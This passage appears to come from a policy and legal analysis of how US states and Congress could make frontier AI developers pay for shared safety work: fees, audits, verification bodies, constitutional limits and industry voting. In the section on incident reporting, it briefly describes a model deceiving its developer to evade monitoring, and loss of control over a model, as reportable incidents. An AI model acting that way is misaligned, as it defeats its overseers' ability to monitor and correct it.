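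Illinois's enrolled text, the version both chambers passed, specifies how to calculate the total more precisely than New York's does. Each developer pays a pro rata share of what the agency expects to spend on administering the Act in the current year, plus any deficit from earlier years. If the agency estimates $3 million and spends $3.5 million, it can add the missing $500,000 to a later year's fees. If it spends only $2.5 million, the fee section does not require it to refund the difference, and the fees are "nonrefundable unless otherwise indicated". Like New York, Illinois does not say what measure to use in dividing the total, and it sets no maximum. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* described the amount as "unspecified".

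The penalties for not filing or not paying match New York's. Larger fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, go into a fund for projects run by the Attorney General. They do not reduce what developers owe toward the cost of administering the Act, and the Act does not reserve them for AI safety.

Illinois is also the first state to require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor, a duty separate from the fee. They must do so every year from 1 January 2028, and a developer that crosses the threshold later has 90 days to do so. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the Act's transparency requirements and followed its own safety framework, the published document that sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. The auditor does not have to test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. A developer could therefore pass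 the audit with a weak framework that it follows carefully.

The Act has rules meant to keep the auditor honest. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the payment depend on the result. The auditor must see unredacted documents and disclose any conflicts of interest in its report. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. But the Act does not stop a developer from hiring a different auditor the year after a critical report. Koivula and Tlaie worry about the pressure this creates, which a ban on payment by results does not remove.

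Illinois's fee also starts a year before the audits and the duty to publish a framework. In 2027, the state will mainly charge developers for registration, incident reporting and preparation for those later duties.

### Federal bills

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, looks similar. Under the text of 22 July 2026, a large frontier developer could not operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The penalty for not paying would be $10,000 a day. This penalty is much clearer than the state ones because it applies to a firm that registers and then refuses to pay.

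But the federal fee would be small. Section 4(k)(4) requires the Under Secretary to collect enough to offset the expenses of administering "this subsection", and subsection (k) covers only registration, which means receiving firms' statements and publishing a list of those that filed. The fee would not pay for handling incident reports, which come under subsection (g), or for writing the rules on safety frameworks. The Commerce Department would have to fund that work another way, most likely from its annual appropriation. In New York and Illinois, the equivalent wording is "this article" and "this Act", which both refer to the whole law.

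The bill would define a large developer as one that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This would include a well-funded start-up that had hardly begun to sell anything, which New York's revenue test would miss. Large developers would also have to hire an auditor every year, under rules close to those in Illinois.

A very large frontier developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would need a second outside reviewer, an independent verification organisation (IVO). IVOs would be private bodies licensed by the Under Secretary. The auditor would check whether a company had followed its framework, while the IVO would judge whether the framework and the company's safety practices were good enough. This would take much more judgement than a compliance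 audit, because the bill requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

An IVO would report at least every six months to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not hide a bad result. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would then have a week to give an opinion on whether the plan was adequate. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model. The Under Secretary could also order extra reviews, for instance after a serious incident.

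This would bring a lot of money into evaluation, but the bill sets up no common fund. Each developer would hire its own IVO from the licensed bodies. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and could revoke the licence of an IVO that had lost its independence. The head of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the industry. These safeguards should help, but an IVO would still depend on developers to rehire it. It would also be largely immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. An IVO that missed a danger might lose its licence, but unlike the insurer in Trout's proposal, it would not have to pay for the damage.

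The duty to hire an IVO would begin a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with capacity to take on a client, so it would never begin if no suitable organisation applied. The bill has no fund to help new evaluators get started, although small evaluators are the most likely to need equipment and staff before their first contract.

An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, relied much more on public money, combining $100 million a year in appropriations with licensing fees. The appropriation alone would have matched what Obernolte called CAISI's real need. Taxpayers would have paid for most of the government's new capacity unless the licensing fees had been very large. Neither the draft nor the FRONTIER Act is law, so developers owe nothing under either.

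### California and the proposed RAISE Act 2.0

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, appears to charge developers no fee or levy, though the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. The law requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Neither The Paypers' summary nor the comparison in Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* mentions a fee. The law also creates CalCompute, a public computing cloud that is a kind of shared infrastructure, but there is no sign that AI developers must pay for it.

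New York lawmakers have proposed a second version of the RAISE Act before the original takes effect. RAISE Act 2.0 would require annual outside audits and raise the maximum fines to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. StateScoop reported in *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) that the state would license the auditors and might gain power to limit developers' computing resources.

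Neither article describes a new charge, but the bill could change what developers pay under the existing one. It would extend the law to any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years. If the existing charge applied to these developers too, more companies would share the cost. But the total would probably grow, because the state would have to license auditors and read quarterly reports on research that AI systems carry out.

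The table shows where the money goes under each law or bill.

| Law or bill | Who pays | For what | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Administering the whole Act | Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 fee, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Administering the whole Act, plus past deficits | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
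| Illinois SB 315 audit, from January 2028 | Each large frontier developer | Auditing its own compliance | The auditor it hires |
| FRONTIER Act fee (bill) | Large frontier developers, on a different definition | Registration only | Commerce Department |
| FRONTIER Act audit (bill) | Each large frontier developer | Auditing its own compliance | The auditor it hires |
| FRONTIER Act verification (bill) | Each very large frontier developer | Judging its own risk management | The licensed IVO it hires |
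| California SB 53, in force | Apparently nobody | No known charge | Nobody |
| RAISE Act 2.0 (bill) | Each developer it covers | Auditing its own safety practices | State-licensed auditors |

### What these charges leave unfunded

The state charges will pay for some work on safety incidents. New York's DIGIT must set up a channel for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents, review what developers submit and, from 2028, publish an annual report with anonymised information. Developers must usually report incidents within 72 hours. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Illinois will run a similar system. This work is a small part of the shared safety infrastructure that the industry lacks, and developers will have to pay for it.

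DIGIT has no duty to investigate an incident on the spot, help contain it or warn other companies, so it is still far from a response service. The reports are exempt from New York's public records law, so outside teams cannot search them to see whether others have had the same problem. DIGIT may share the reports with other government bodies, and Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests using a platform that financial regulators already have. That would be a cheap improvement, but it would connect governments with each other rather than with the companies under attack.

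New York's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. It also covers theft of a model or loss of control over one, but only if someone is killed or injured. The only other case it covers is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 would probably not have qualified unless OpenAI's models had deceived the company in this way. The FRONTIER Act would cover any loss of control over a frontier model, even if no one was hurt, so the breach would have been more likely to qualify.

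The gap is wider for testing. Neither state law requires officials to evaluate models. New York has a public evaluation centre, but developers did not pay to create it. The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, at Binghamton University, began with $30 million from donors and $25 million from the state, according to SUNY (2026), the state university system. More than 80 scientists will contribute, using Empire AI's computers. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the centre can study only what AI companies disclose publicly. More money from developers would not solve that problem without a right to examine models before release.

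The centre will also help DIGIT review the safety frameworks that companies submit. If DIGIT paid for this help, the department might count the payment as a direct cost of administering the Act, and the charge on developers would then fund a little outside expertise. It would be harder to justify charging developers for the centre's general research, such as its work on uses of AI in medicine.

New York could turn its charge into a levy for shared testing with a fairly short amendment. Developers must already pay for administering whatever obligations the Act imposes, so lawmakers could add a duty for DIGIT to test models and maintain a public test suite. Illinois could do the same. Congress would have to change the FRONTIER Act's fee clause as well as add a testing duty, because a duty outside subsection (k) would not count towards the fee.

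Such an amendment would raise developers' bills. If DIGIT spent an extra $50 million a year on testing, five developers with equal shares would each owe another $10 million, on top of perhaps $2 million for administration. They would then have much more reason to challenge the charge in court, where they could argue that the state was taxing them for a public service rather than recovering the cost of regulating them.

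## Can US governments impose such a levy?

Congress can make AI developers pay for shared safety work. A state can too, if it charges companies based elsewhere only a fair share. Most of the legal risk comes from how the levy is drafted. An agency can lose in court if it sets a charge that no statute clearly authorises, and even a legislature can lose if it bills companies for things they did long ago.

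### Taxes and fees

The main federal case on the difference between a tax and a fee concerned cable television. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) spent about $1.145 million a year on regulating cable companies and wanted them to cover the cost. It charged each company 30 cents per subscriber per year, about 0.5% of typical subscription revenue. It relied on a 1952 statute that allows federal agencies to charge for their services.

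The cable companies' trade association sued and won in *National Cable Television Assn., Inc. v. United States* (1974). The U.S. Supreme Court said that Congress may tax people purely on their ability to pay and "disregard benefits bestowed by the Government on a taxpayer". A fee, by contrast, follows from a voluntary act, such as applying for permission to practise medicine, and buys a benefit that the rest of society does not share.

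A legislature can tax a company without its consent. A company can often avoid a fee by not asking for the service, but it owes a tax even if it wants nothing in return. If Congress taxed each large developer $10 million a year to fund CAISI, a developer that thought CAISI's tests were useless would still have to pay.

The FCC lost because the U.S. Supreme Court refused to read the 1952 statute as letting agencies tax. Under that statute, an agency may charge only for the value that the payer receives. The FCC had instead set its fees to recover all its costs, including the cost of work that protected the public. In a companion case, *Federal Power Commission v. New England Power*, the Court rejected annual charges on whole industries. It held that an agency may charge a fee only to a company or group that has applied for a service or received a specific benefit.

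CAISI would face the same problem if it tried to charge developers under the 1952 statute. Suppose it spent $4 million on examining models that developers had submitted and $6 million on a public incident database. It could charge for the value of the examinations, but it would struggle to pass on the other $6 million, because the database would serve everyone.

Congress could remove this obstacle by passing a specific law. In the cable ruling, the Court interpreted one statute and set no constitutional limit on how much of an agency's costs an industry can be made to pay. The majority worried about Congress handing over its taxing power, but read the statute narrowly to avoid deciding whether it could. Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Brennan, wrote separately that he saw no serious constitutional problem if Congress had authorised the charges. The Court took much the same view in *Skinner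 v. Mid-America Pipeline* (1989), a close precedent for an AI safety levy, when it upheld charges on pipeline companies to fund federal safety regulation.

### Why a president cannot order a levy

In 2025, President Trump imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which allows a president to regulate imports during a national emergency. The tariffs included a 25% duty on most goods from Canada and Mexico, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Learning Resources, Inc., et al., v. Trump* (2026). On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the statute gives the president no power to impose tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts's opinion affirmed a lower court's decision against the tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the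 International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026).

The Court's reasoning matters more for AI than the result, because the Court treated regulating and taxing as different powers. Many agencies may regulate an industry but not tax it. *The Supreme Court Update* (Brantingham, Blodger and colleagues, 2026) also discusses this comparison. The Commerce Department therefore could not infer a power to collect a levy from a general power to regulate AI exports or set testing standards.

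An AI levy would be tiny compared with the tariffs, but that would not help the government much in court, because the tariff ruling rests on ordinary interpretation of the statute, which applies to small charges as well. A government lawyer could argue that a $50 million levy falls outside the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political importance. But the part of the Roberts opinion that relied on this doctrine lacked a majority.

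The FRONTIER Act's fee clause is the kind of explicit authority that an agency needs.

### Limits on Congress

Even with a clear statute, developers could raise some constitutional objections.

#### The Origination Clause

The Constitution requires all "Bills for raising Revenue" to start in the House of Representatives. A developer who used this rule to challenge a levy that began in the Senate would probably lose. In *United States v. Munoz-Flores* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled that a law imposing a special charge on people convicted of federal crimes was not a revenue bill. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Reconciliation*, a law falls outside the rule if it creates a particular programme and raises money for that programme rather than for the government generally.

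A levy reserved for AI testing would fit this description. One that collected $500 million, spent $50 million on testing and sent the rest to the Treasury would look much more like a revenue bill. Congress can avoid the dispute by starting the bill in the House, as Casar did with the token tax.

#### Takings

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *United States v. Sperry Corp.* (1989), Sperry had settled a claim against Iran, and the government kept about 1.5% of the money to help pay for the tribunal that handled such claims. Sperry objected that it had gained little from the tribunal because it had negotiated its own settlement. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the deduction as a reasonable user fee, and said that such fees do not have to match each payer's use of a service exactly.

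A developer therefore could not demand a lower charge just because it had used a shared test facility far less than a competitor had. It would have a better case if the charge were so large that it was clearly not a fee, but Congress could respond by calling the charge a tax and relying on its taxing power.

#### Charges for past conduct

Retroactive charges are riskier. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), the Supreme Court considered a 1992 law that made companies pay for the health care of retired coal miners. Eastern had moved its coal business into a subsidiary in 1965 and later sold the subsidiary, but the law left Eastern owing an estimated $50 million to $100 million. Five justices ruled for Eastern, but for different reasons. Four called the charge a taking. Justice Kennedy rejected that theory but found that such severe retroactivity violated due process, the constitutional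 guarantee of basic fairness in law. The four dissenters also rejected the takings theory, so it lacked a majority.

American Economy Insurance Company's *Reply Brief for Petitioners* (2018) argued that the split had confused lower courts. The company had reason to stress the confusion because it wanted the Supreme Court to take its case. The case also shows how hard such challenges are to win. New York had run a fund that paid injured workers whose closed compensation cases reopened years later. In 2013, the legislature closed the fund to new applications, so insurers had to pay for later reopenings themselves, even under old policies whose premiums had not accounted for them. The insurance industry's rating board estimated the total cost at $1.1 billion to $1.6 billion, and the roughly 20 insurers that sued estimated their share at about $62 million.

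In *American Economy Ins. Co. v State of New York* (2017), New York's highest court assumed that the change was retroactive and upheld it anyway. The insurers conceded that a duty to pay money cannot be a taking unless it affects some identifiable property right, and the court found no such right. Due process required only a rational reason to apply the change to old policies, and the state had one because waiting for those policies to run off would have delayed savings for employers by years.

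AI developers could argue that their situation differs from this case. Workers' compensation insurers had long been heavily regulated, and in their contracts they expressly accepted the risk that the law would change. A developer that trained a model in 2023 had much less reason to expect a later charge for it. Suppose Congress imposed a one-off charge of $100 million for every model a company had ever trained using more than 10^26 operations, even if the company had since left the business. A company that had stopped training such models would be in a position fairly close to Eastern's.

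A law may draw on past facts without being retroactive, according to an earlier Supreme Court opinion that the New York court quoted. New York can therefore use a developer's 2026 revenue to decide whether the developer owes a charge for operating in 2027.

### Charging a Californian developer in New York

States can also tax, but the Constitution stops them from using taxes to burden business in other states. Under the usual test, from *Complete Auto Transit v. Brady* (1977), a state tax on interstate business must fall on an activity with a substantial connection to the state, be fairly apportioned, not discriminate against interstate commerce, and be fairly related to what the state provides. Courts use a similar but separate test for user fees, which must roughly reflect the payer's use of a service and not be excessive.

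New York could easily show a connection to a developer that has all its staff and computers in California but whose model answers questions for paying customers in New York. Since *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), a company does not need an office or warehouse in a state to owe tax there, and substantial sales to New Yorkers should be enough. The connection is harder to show if the developer only publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and someone else downloads and runs it in New York. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act applies to models "operating in whole or in part" in the state, so New York might try to charge such a developer, but the developer could argue that someone else did the business in New York.

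Apportionment is the greater legal risk. Courts often test it by asking what would happen if every state passed the same tax. If all 50 states charged 0.1% of worldwide revenue, a developer active in every state would pay 5%, while one active in a single state would pay 0.1%. If each state charged 0.1% of only the revenue earned there, neither developer would pay more than 0.1% in total.

New York has lost a case on this point. It required property insurers to join a pool that covered buildings no ordinary insurer would take, and to share the pool's losses in proportion to their New York premiums. In 1971 the legislature added a cap to protect small local companies. No insurer had to pay more than 1% of its net worth in any year, and the others covered the difference. Suppose two insurers with equal New York premiums had to cover a $10 million loss. Without the cap, each would pay $5 million.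 With it, if the smaller insurer was worth $100 million, it would pay $1 million and the larger one $9 million.

Seven large out-of-state insurers sued. In *American Insurance v. Lewis* (1980), the New York Court of Appeals struck down the cap because it based the extra payment on nationwide wealth, without trying to work out how much of it related to New York. The state argued that the payment was a condition of a licence rather than a tax. The court replied that the payments were a tax, whatever the legislature called them, because they supported a programme for the general public and had nothing to do with the cost of licensing or the benefits to the payers.

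The court did not object to making unwilling insurers join the pool, or to dividing losses among them according to their New York premiums. A state that wants AI developers to pay for a common service can therefore copy the pool but should avoid the cap.

The RAISE Act does not set a formula for pro rata shares, so the Department of Financial Services could still make this mistake. Suppose it had to recover $11 million from two developers that each earned $1 billion in New York, one with $20 billion in worldwide revenue and the other with $2 billion. Shares based on worldwide revenue would be $10 million and $1 million, while shares based on New York revenue would be $5.5 million each. The state could defend using worldwide revenue by arguing that the charge is a fee for supervision and that larger developers need more supervision. New York revenue would still be a safer base if the state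 can measure it. Computing power would be a particularly awkward base, since a developer may do all its training outside the state.

The ban on discrimination is less of a problem because the charge applies equally to developers from every state. A challenger might point out that the research exemption covers only universities "in New York State", but this matters little unless a university elsewhere trains a frontier model and has over $500 million in revenue.

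Under the last part of the test, the Supreme Court has never required a state tax to equal the cost of the services the payer receives. In *Commonwealth Edison v. Montana* (1981), it upheld a coal tax of up to 30% of the sale price. A modest tax on AI sales in New York would probably pass.

### What New York's insurers had to pay for

The best evidence on what New York's AI charge could cover comes from a long dispute over a similar charge on insurers. The same department bills insurers pro rata for its operating expenses, "including all direct and indirect costs", a phrase the RAISE Act also uses.

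In 2008, New York's legislature began billing insurers for other programmes, most of them run by agencies other than the insurance department. Domestic insurers were already contributing more than $340 million, including $111 million for programmes outside the department, according to Claims Journal's *New York Insurers Object to $140M in ‘Back-Door Taxes’* (2008). It also reported that a proposal that December would have added another $140 million. The New York Insurance Association, which represents property and casualty insurers, later claimed that the state had wrongly charged them $1.8 billion over five years. The association's president complained in Insurance Journal's *NYIA* (2015) that some of the money went to the prison and health departments.

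The insurers sued and lost. In *New York Ins. Assn., Inc. v State of New York* (2016), the New York Appellate Division, Third Department, set out the state's test for telling a tax from a fee. The court looks at the purpose of a charge, how the state uses the money and what the payers get, rather than at the charge's name. A charge is a tax if the spending is not reasonably necessary for the agency's regulatory purposes, or if it does not primarily or proportionately benefit the regulated firms.

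The court applied this standard leniently. It accepted charges for programmes that other agencies ran because employees who worked on them gave sworn statements about how each one served the department's purposes, and the insurers did not produce enough evidence to rebut them. In *New York Ins. Ass'n v. State* (2017), the New York Court of Appeals denied permission for a further appeal, which left the decision in place but did not endorse its reasoning.

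This suggests that New York could charge AI developers for more than DIGIT's paperwork. If lawmakers required DIGIT to test frontier models, an outside laboratory's work on those tests would clearly serve a regulatory purpose. A public test suite would be almost as easy to defend. Retraining for workers who lost jobs to AI would be much harder to describe as part of regulating frontier developers. The decision does not bind courts in Illinois, which may apply their own legal test.

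But DIGIT could not add such programmes on its own authority, because the RAISE Act limits the charge to the cost of administering the Act's own obligations. In the insurance case, the legislature had passed a law for that year that overrode the normal rules and required the department to collect its entire appropriation, including the money for other agencies' programmes. New York lawmakers could use a budget bill to charge AI developers in the same way.

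If a court decided that an enlarged AI charge was really a tax, the law imposing it would also have to satisfy New York's constitution, which requires a tax law to state distinctly the tax and what it will pay for. The RAISE Act names a purpose but no rate, maximum or levy base, so its present wording would be a weak basis for a tax.

The insurers' case also shows that developers' levy payments could end up funding ordinary government. The state collected more than the department spent and moved over $89 million of the surplus into its general fund. The insurers called this a taking, because the law had promised to refund or credit any overpayment. The court disagreed because their right to a refund would have become fixed only at the end of each fiscal year, and the legislature had changed the rules before then. It did not decide whether the transfers turned part of the charge into a tax,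 because the insurers had not made that claim.

Clearer promises in a statute can protect the money. Between 1970 and 1973, insurers paid into a New York fund that covered the customers of failed insurance companies. The law entitled them to the income on their contributions, required the state to keep the fund separate and pledged the state's faith and credit for its safekeeping. The legislature later diverted the income and moved $87 million of the fund into the general budget, in return for a promise of future appropriations. The insurers won in *Alliance of American Insurers v. Chu* (1991), where the New York Court of Appeals held that the state could change the terms for future contributions but could not take the income on old ones or remove assets that would produce it.

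The court stressed that its decision depended on the statutory wording for that fund. It had earlier let the state take $190 million from a different insurance fund whose law gave policyholders no such rights. The RAISE Act's charging clause has no refund promise or separate fund, so AI developers would have weaker protection than either group of insurers. A legislature that wanted to reassure developers could copy the statutory wording from the 1991 case.

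Developers would also have to challenge the calculation of a bill quickly. The 2016 court gave insurers only four months from each quarterly invoice to do so. A developer that waited for the final bill of the year could lose the right to contest most of it, although it would have six years to argue that the law itself was unconstitutional.

### Could federal law remove the state charges?

Under the doctrine of preemption, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that aimed to limit state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. It also threatened some states' broadband funding and called for a federal bill to override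 conflicting state rules.

The order cannot cancel New York's charge by itself. The task force would have to persuade a court that the Constitution or an existing federal law overrides the Act. One argument suggested in the order, that state laws unlawfully regulate interstate commerce, would raise questions like those in *Complete Auto*. New York can prepare for them by basing the charge on business done in the state.

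Congress has much more power here, and the effect of a federal law on the charge would depend on its wording. In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 that July. The ban expressly covered taxes and fees, except reasonable fees that treated AI like comparable systems. It would probably have blocked a charge on frontier developers alone. Representative Michael Baumgartner's American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act, introduced in September 2025, would suspend many state AI laws for five years. It could also block the charge if a court read the charge as part of a state's AI regulation.

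A narrower federal law might override only the safety duties a state imposes, without mentioning money. New York's charge would then shrink even if no court struck it down, because the state would have fewer duties to administer. If DIGIT spent $10 million a year and Congress removed duties that accounted for $8 million, only $2 million would be left to divide among the companies charged. If Congress also removed the ban on operating without registering and paying, the state would have trouble collecting even that.

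The RAISE Act already allows a milder version of this. DIGIT may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's. Developers that choose this route must send copies of their federal reports to the state. DIGIT would have less to check, but developers would still have to register and pay the charge.

A separate state tax on AI revenue, reserved for safety testing, would be more durable than a fee whose size depends on how many safety duties the state enforces. To end it, Congress would probably have to override the tax itself. If Congress overrode only the safety duties, the state might lose the right to demand access to models, and it would still need something useful to spend the money on.

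Federal preemption could also leave less money for oversight overall. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and made its duties exclusive, the states would lose most of what they now plan to collect, and the federal registration fee would not replace it unless Congress widened the fee or appropriated more money.

The table sets out the most serious legal objection to each way of designing a levy.

| Design | Strongest objection | How a legislature could reduce the risk |
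|---|---|---|
| Regulatory fee for testing and incident response | Much of the work benefits the public, so the charge is really a tax that an agency has no power to impose | Give the agency a specific duty to do the work and explicit authority to recover its full cost |
| Earmarked tax on AI revenue | For a state, it may reach business done elsewhere; for Congress, the legal objections are weak | Tax only revenue earned in the state, and write the rate and purpose into the law |
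| One-off retroactive charge on models already trained | It imposes a large, unforeseeable cost for past conduct, as in *Eastern Enterprises* | Charge for current operations, using past revenue or computing power only to calculate the amount |

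## Can a majority of developers bind those that refuse?

A majority of AI developers cannot make the others pay on its own authority, but a legislature can. The legislature may let developers vote on whether the charge takes effect, just as farmers vote on many American farm levies. The U.S. Supreme Court has accepted such votes, but a procedure that works for thousands of farmers can give odd results in an industry with five large firms.

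### Why an industry body cannot bind outsiders

A contract binds only the companies that sign it. An association's rules can let a majority raise every member's dues, and companies accept those rules when they join. If the Frontier Model Forum had such a rule, a majority of its members could vote to charge every member $10 million a year for shared testing. A member that voted against the charge would still have to pay it until it resigned. A developer that had never joined would owe nothing, even if every other developer had voted for the charge.

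Binding a dissenting firm therefore takes legislation. New York and Illinois imposed their charges without asking developers to vote. Some European governments can instead extend an industry agreement to companies outside it. The United States has a related arrangement in farming called the checkoff, a levy that pays for an industry's joint research and promotion. It usually needs the producers' approval.

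### How a checkoff works

The general law for checkoffs is the Commodity Promotion, Research, and Information Act of 1996 (U.S. Code, 2011). It covers only agricultural products, so Congress would have to pass a new law to use the same procedure for AI.

A checkoff begins with a proposed order, the regulation that would create the levy. A producers' association, anyone else the order might affect, or the Secretary of Agriculture can propose one. If the Secretary thinks the proposal serves the Act's purposes, the department publishes it and invites comments. The Secretary then issues the final order, which can differ from the industry's proposal. The order creates a board, and the Secretary appoints its members, mostly from the industry. The board recommends a rate and a budget, but neither takes effect without the Secretary's approval.

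Producers can vote before or after collection starts. The order may provide for a vote at the outset. If it doesn't, the Secretary must hold one within three years of the first payments. The U.S. Code lets each order choose one of three tests for approval:

- a majority of the producers who vote
- supporters who account for a majority of the commodity's volume
- both of these at once

The "first handler", usually the company that buys the crop from the farmer, pays the levy to the board. Importers pay too if the order covers imports. Anyone who wilfully refuses faces a civil penalty of $1,000 to $10,000, and each day of refusal counts as a separate offence.

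Dissenters have only a weak right to a refund. If collection starts before the vote, the board must set aside 10% of the money until the result is known. Suppose it collects $10 million before then. If the producers reject the levy, those who ask for a refund share $1 million, so if everyone asks, they get back only a tenth of what they paid. If the producers approve the levy, nobody gets a refund, not even those who voted against it.

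The exemptions are more useful. An order can exempt very small quantities and credit producers who already pay for similar state or regional programmes. An AI levy could likewise credit a developer that already pays for a public test suite, which would make the levy less likely to replace voluntary spending.

Another vote must take place within seven years of the first payments. The board or 10% of the eligible voters can ask for one sooner. If the producers reject the levy, the Secretary must stop collecting it within 180 days. A producer who thinks the order is illegal can petition the Secretary and then go to court, but the government can keep enforcing it during the case.

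The votes don't give producers complete control, because the Secretary can amend an order without a vote. An order may require a vote before the rate rises, but it doesn't have to.

Some of these rules would need changing for AI. In an industry with 10,000 growers, a dissenter needs 999 others to join in demanding a new vote. With five developers, each firm is 20% of the electorate, so a single firm that lost a vote could immediately demand another. The law would need a minimum interval between votes or a higher threshold for calling one.

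### Why the coal majority lost and the farmers won

In 1936 the U.S. Supreme Court considered a law that let a majority of the coal industry regulate the rest. Producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal could agree with more than half of the miners on maximum working hours for everyone, and similar majorities in each district could set minimum wages. A company that refused to join the scheme had to pay a tax, which the Court regarded as a penalty.

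The Court struck the law down in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). It objected that the majority had received "the power to regulate the affairs of an unwilling minority". The majority were private companies whose interests often conflicted with those of the competitors they would regulate. The legal blog post *a modest revision of accepted wisdom* (2017) reads this part of the ruling as resting on due process rather than on the separation of powers. That reading matters for New York and Illinois because due process binds states as well as Congress, while the federal separation of powers does not bind states.

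Three years later the Court accepted a vote by tobacco growers. Under a 1935 law, the Secretary of Agriculture could require government grading at a tobacco auction market only if two-thirds of the growers who voted agreed. For the market at Oxford, North Carolina, the department sent out more than 8,600 ballots. In the main count, 1,782 of the 1,896 votes were in favour, or 94% of the votes but only about a fifth of the growers who received ballots. Oxford's warehouse owners, who had no vote, complained that warehouses in other towns could still sell ungraded tobacco. The Court ruled against them in *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), reasoning that Congress had made the rule itself and had only limited where it applied by requiring the growers' support.

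In *U. S. v. Rock Royal Co-op* (1939), the Supreme Court upheld, with four justices dissenting, a federal order that set minimum prices for milk in the New York area. The order also made some dealers pay into a common pool, which evened out what farmers received. The Secretary of Agriculture could issue it over the dealers' objections if two-thirds of the farmers approved, counted either by number or by volume of milk. Cooperatives could cast all their members' votes as a block. The majority reasoned that since Congress could have imposed the order without anyone's approval, it could also make the order depend on a vote.

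The difference is that the coal producers could write the rules for their competitors, while the farmers could only accept or reject rules that the government had written. If Congress let developers with two-thirds of the industry's revenue choose a charge and impose it on the rest, the law would be very close to the coal law. If Congress itself set a charge of 0.1% of revenue to pay for CAISI's testing, to take effect only if a majority of developers voted for it, the law would be much closer to the tobacco law.

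This distinction is reasonable because a dissenter with a vote has a chance to defeat a charge that Congress could have imposed anyway. But it may not always hold. If Congress doesn't want the blame for a new charge, it might pass it only because the industry will make the final decision, and then the dissenter does owe money because its competitors voted for the charge.

In 1936, Chief Justice Hughes rejected the government's argument that the coal producers' agreement was just an event that brought the law into force. He wrote in a separate opinion that, on this theory, any private group's orders could become law. But he also wrote the 1939 opinion that accepted the tobacco growers' vote as a condition for regulation. His two positions are consistent if what matters is who decides the rule's content. The coal producers would have set hours and wages, whereas the tobacco growers could not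 change the grading standards.

A group that can veto a rule can also influence its contents. Three large developers might write a proposal, tell the Commerce Department that they will vote against anything else, and get the text they wanted. A court would probably still uphold the levy under *Currin* if officials had real power to change the proposal, but the firms would have chosen most of its terms. Congress could leave them less to bargain over by writing the levy's purpose, base and maximum rate into the statute.

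### Five developers and three voting rules

Suppose five developers, A to E, have 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the industry's revenue. They vote on a $100 million levy, which they would pay in proportion to revenue.

| Voting rule | Smallest groups that can impose the levy | An example |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per firm | Any three firms | C, D and E bind A and B |
| Votes by revenue | A and B; A and C; A, D and E; or B, C and D | A and B bind C, D and E |
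| Both majorities | A, B and any other firm; A, C and D; A, C and E; A, D and E; or B, C and D | A, B and C bind D and E |

With one vote per firm, the three smallest developers (C, D and E) could make the other two pay $70 million while paying $30 million themselves. If votes were weighted by revenue, the two largest (A and B) could bind everyone else. Requiring both majorities prevents both results, because C, D and E have too little revenue and A and B would need a third firm. But none of the three rules protects a developer that objects alone, because the other four are a majority of firms and have at least 60% of the revenue.

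In this example, raising the threshold to two-thirds of revenue would help the largest firm without protecting the small ones. A and B would still have enough with 70%, and A would gain a veto because the other four firms together have only 60%. The milk law's test, two-thirds by number *or* by volume, would also let A and B bind the rest.

The voting rule matters even more if developers can vote on how to divide the bill. Equal shares of $20 million would save A $20 million and B $10 million, but would raise E's bill from $5 million to $20 million. If votes were weighted by revenue, A and B could impose this change. If the law also required a majority of firms, A and B would need support from C, D or E, all of which would pay more under equal shares. If the law required only a majority of firms, C, D and E could make A and B pay everything.

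Counting firms is also complicated. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, so a law would have to specify whether companies with close ties get one vote or two. It would need to treat subsidiaries as part of their parent, or a large developer could gain votes by splitting itself up.

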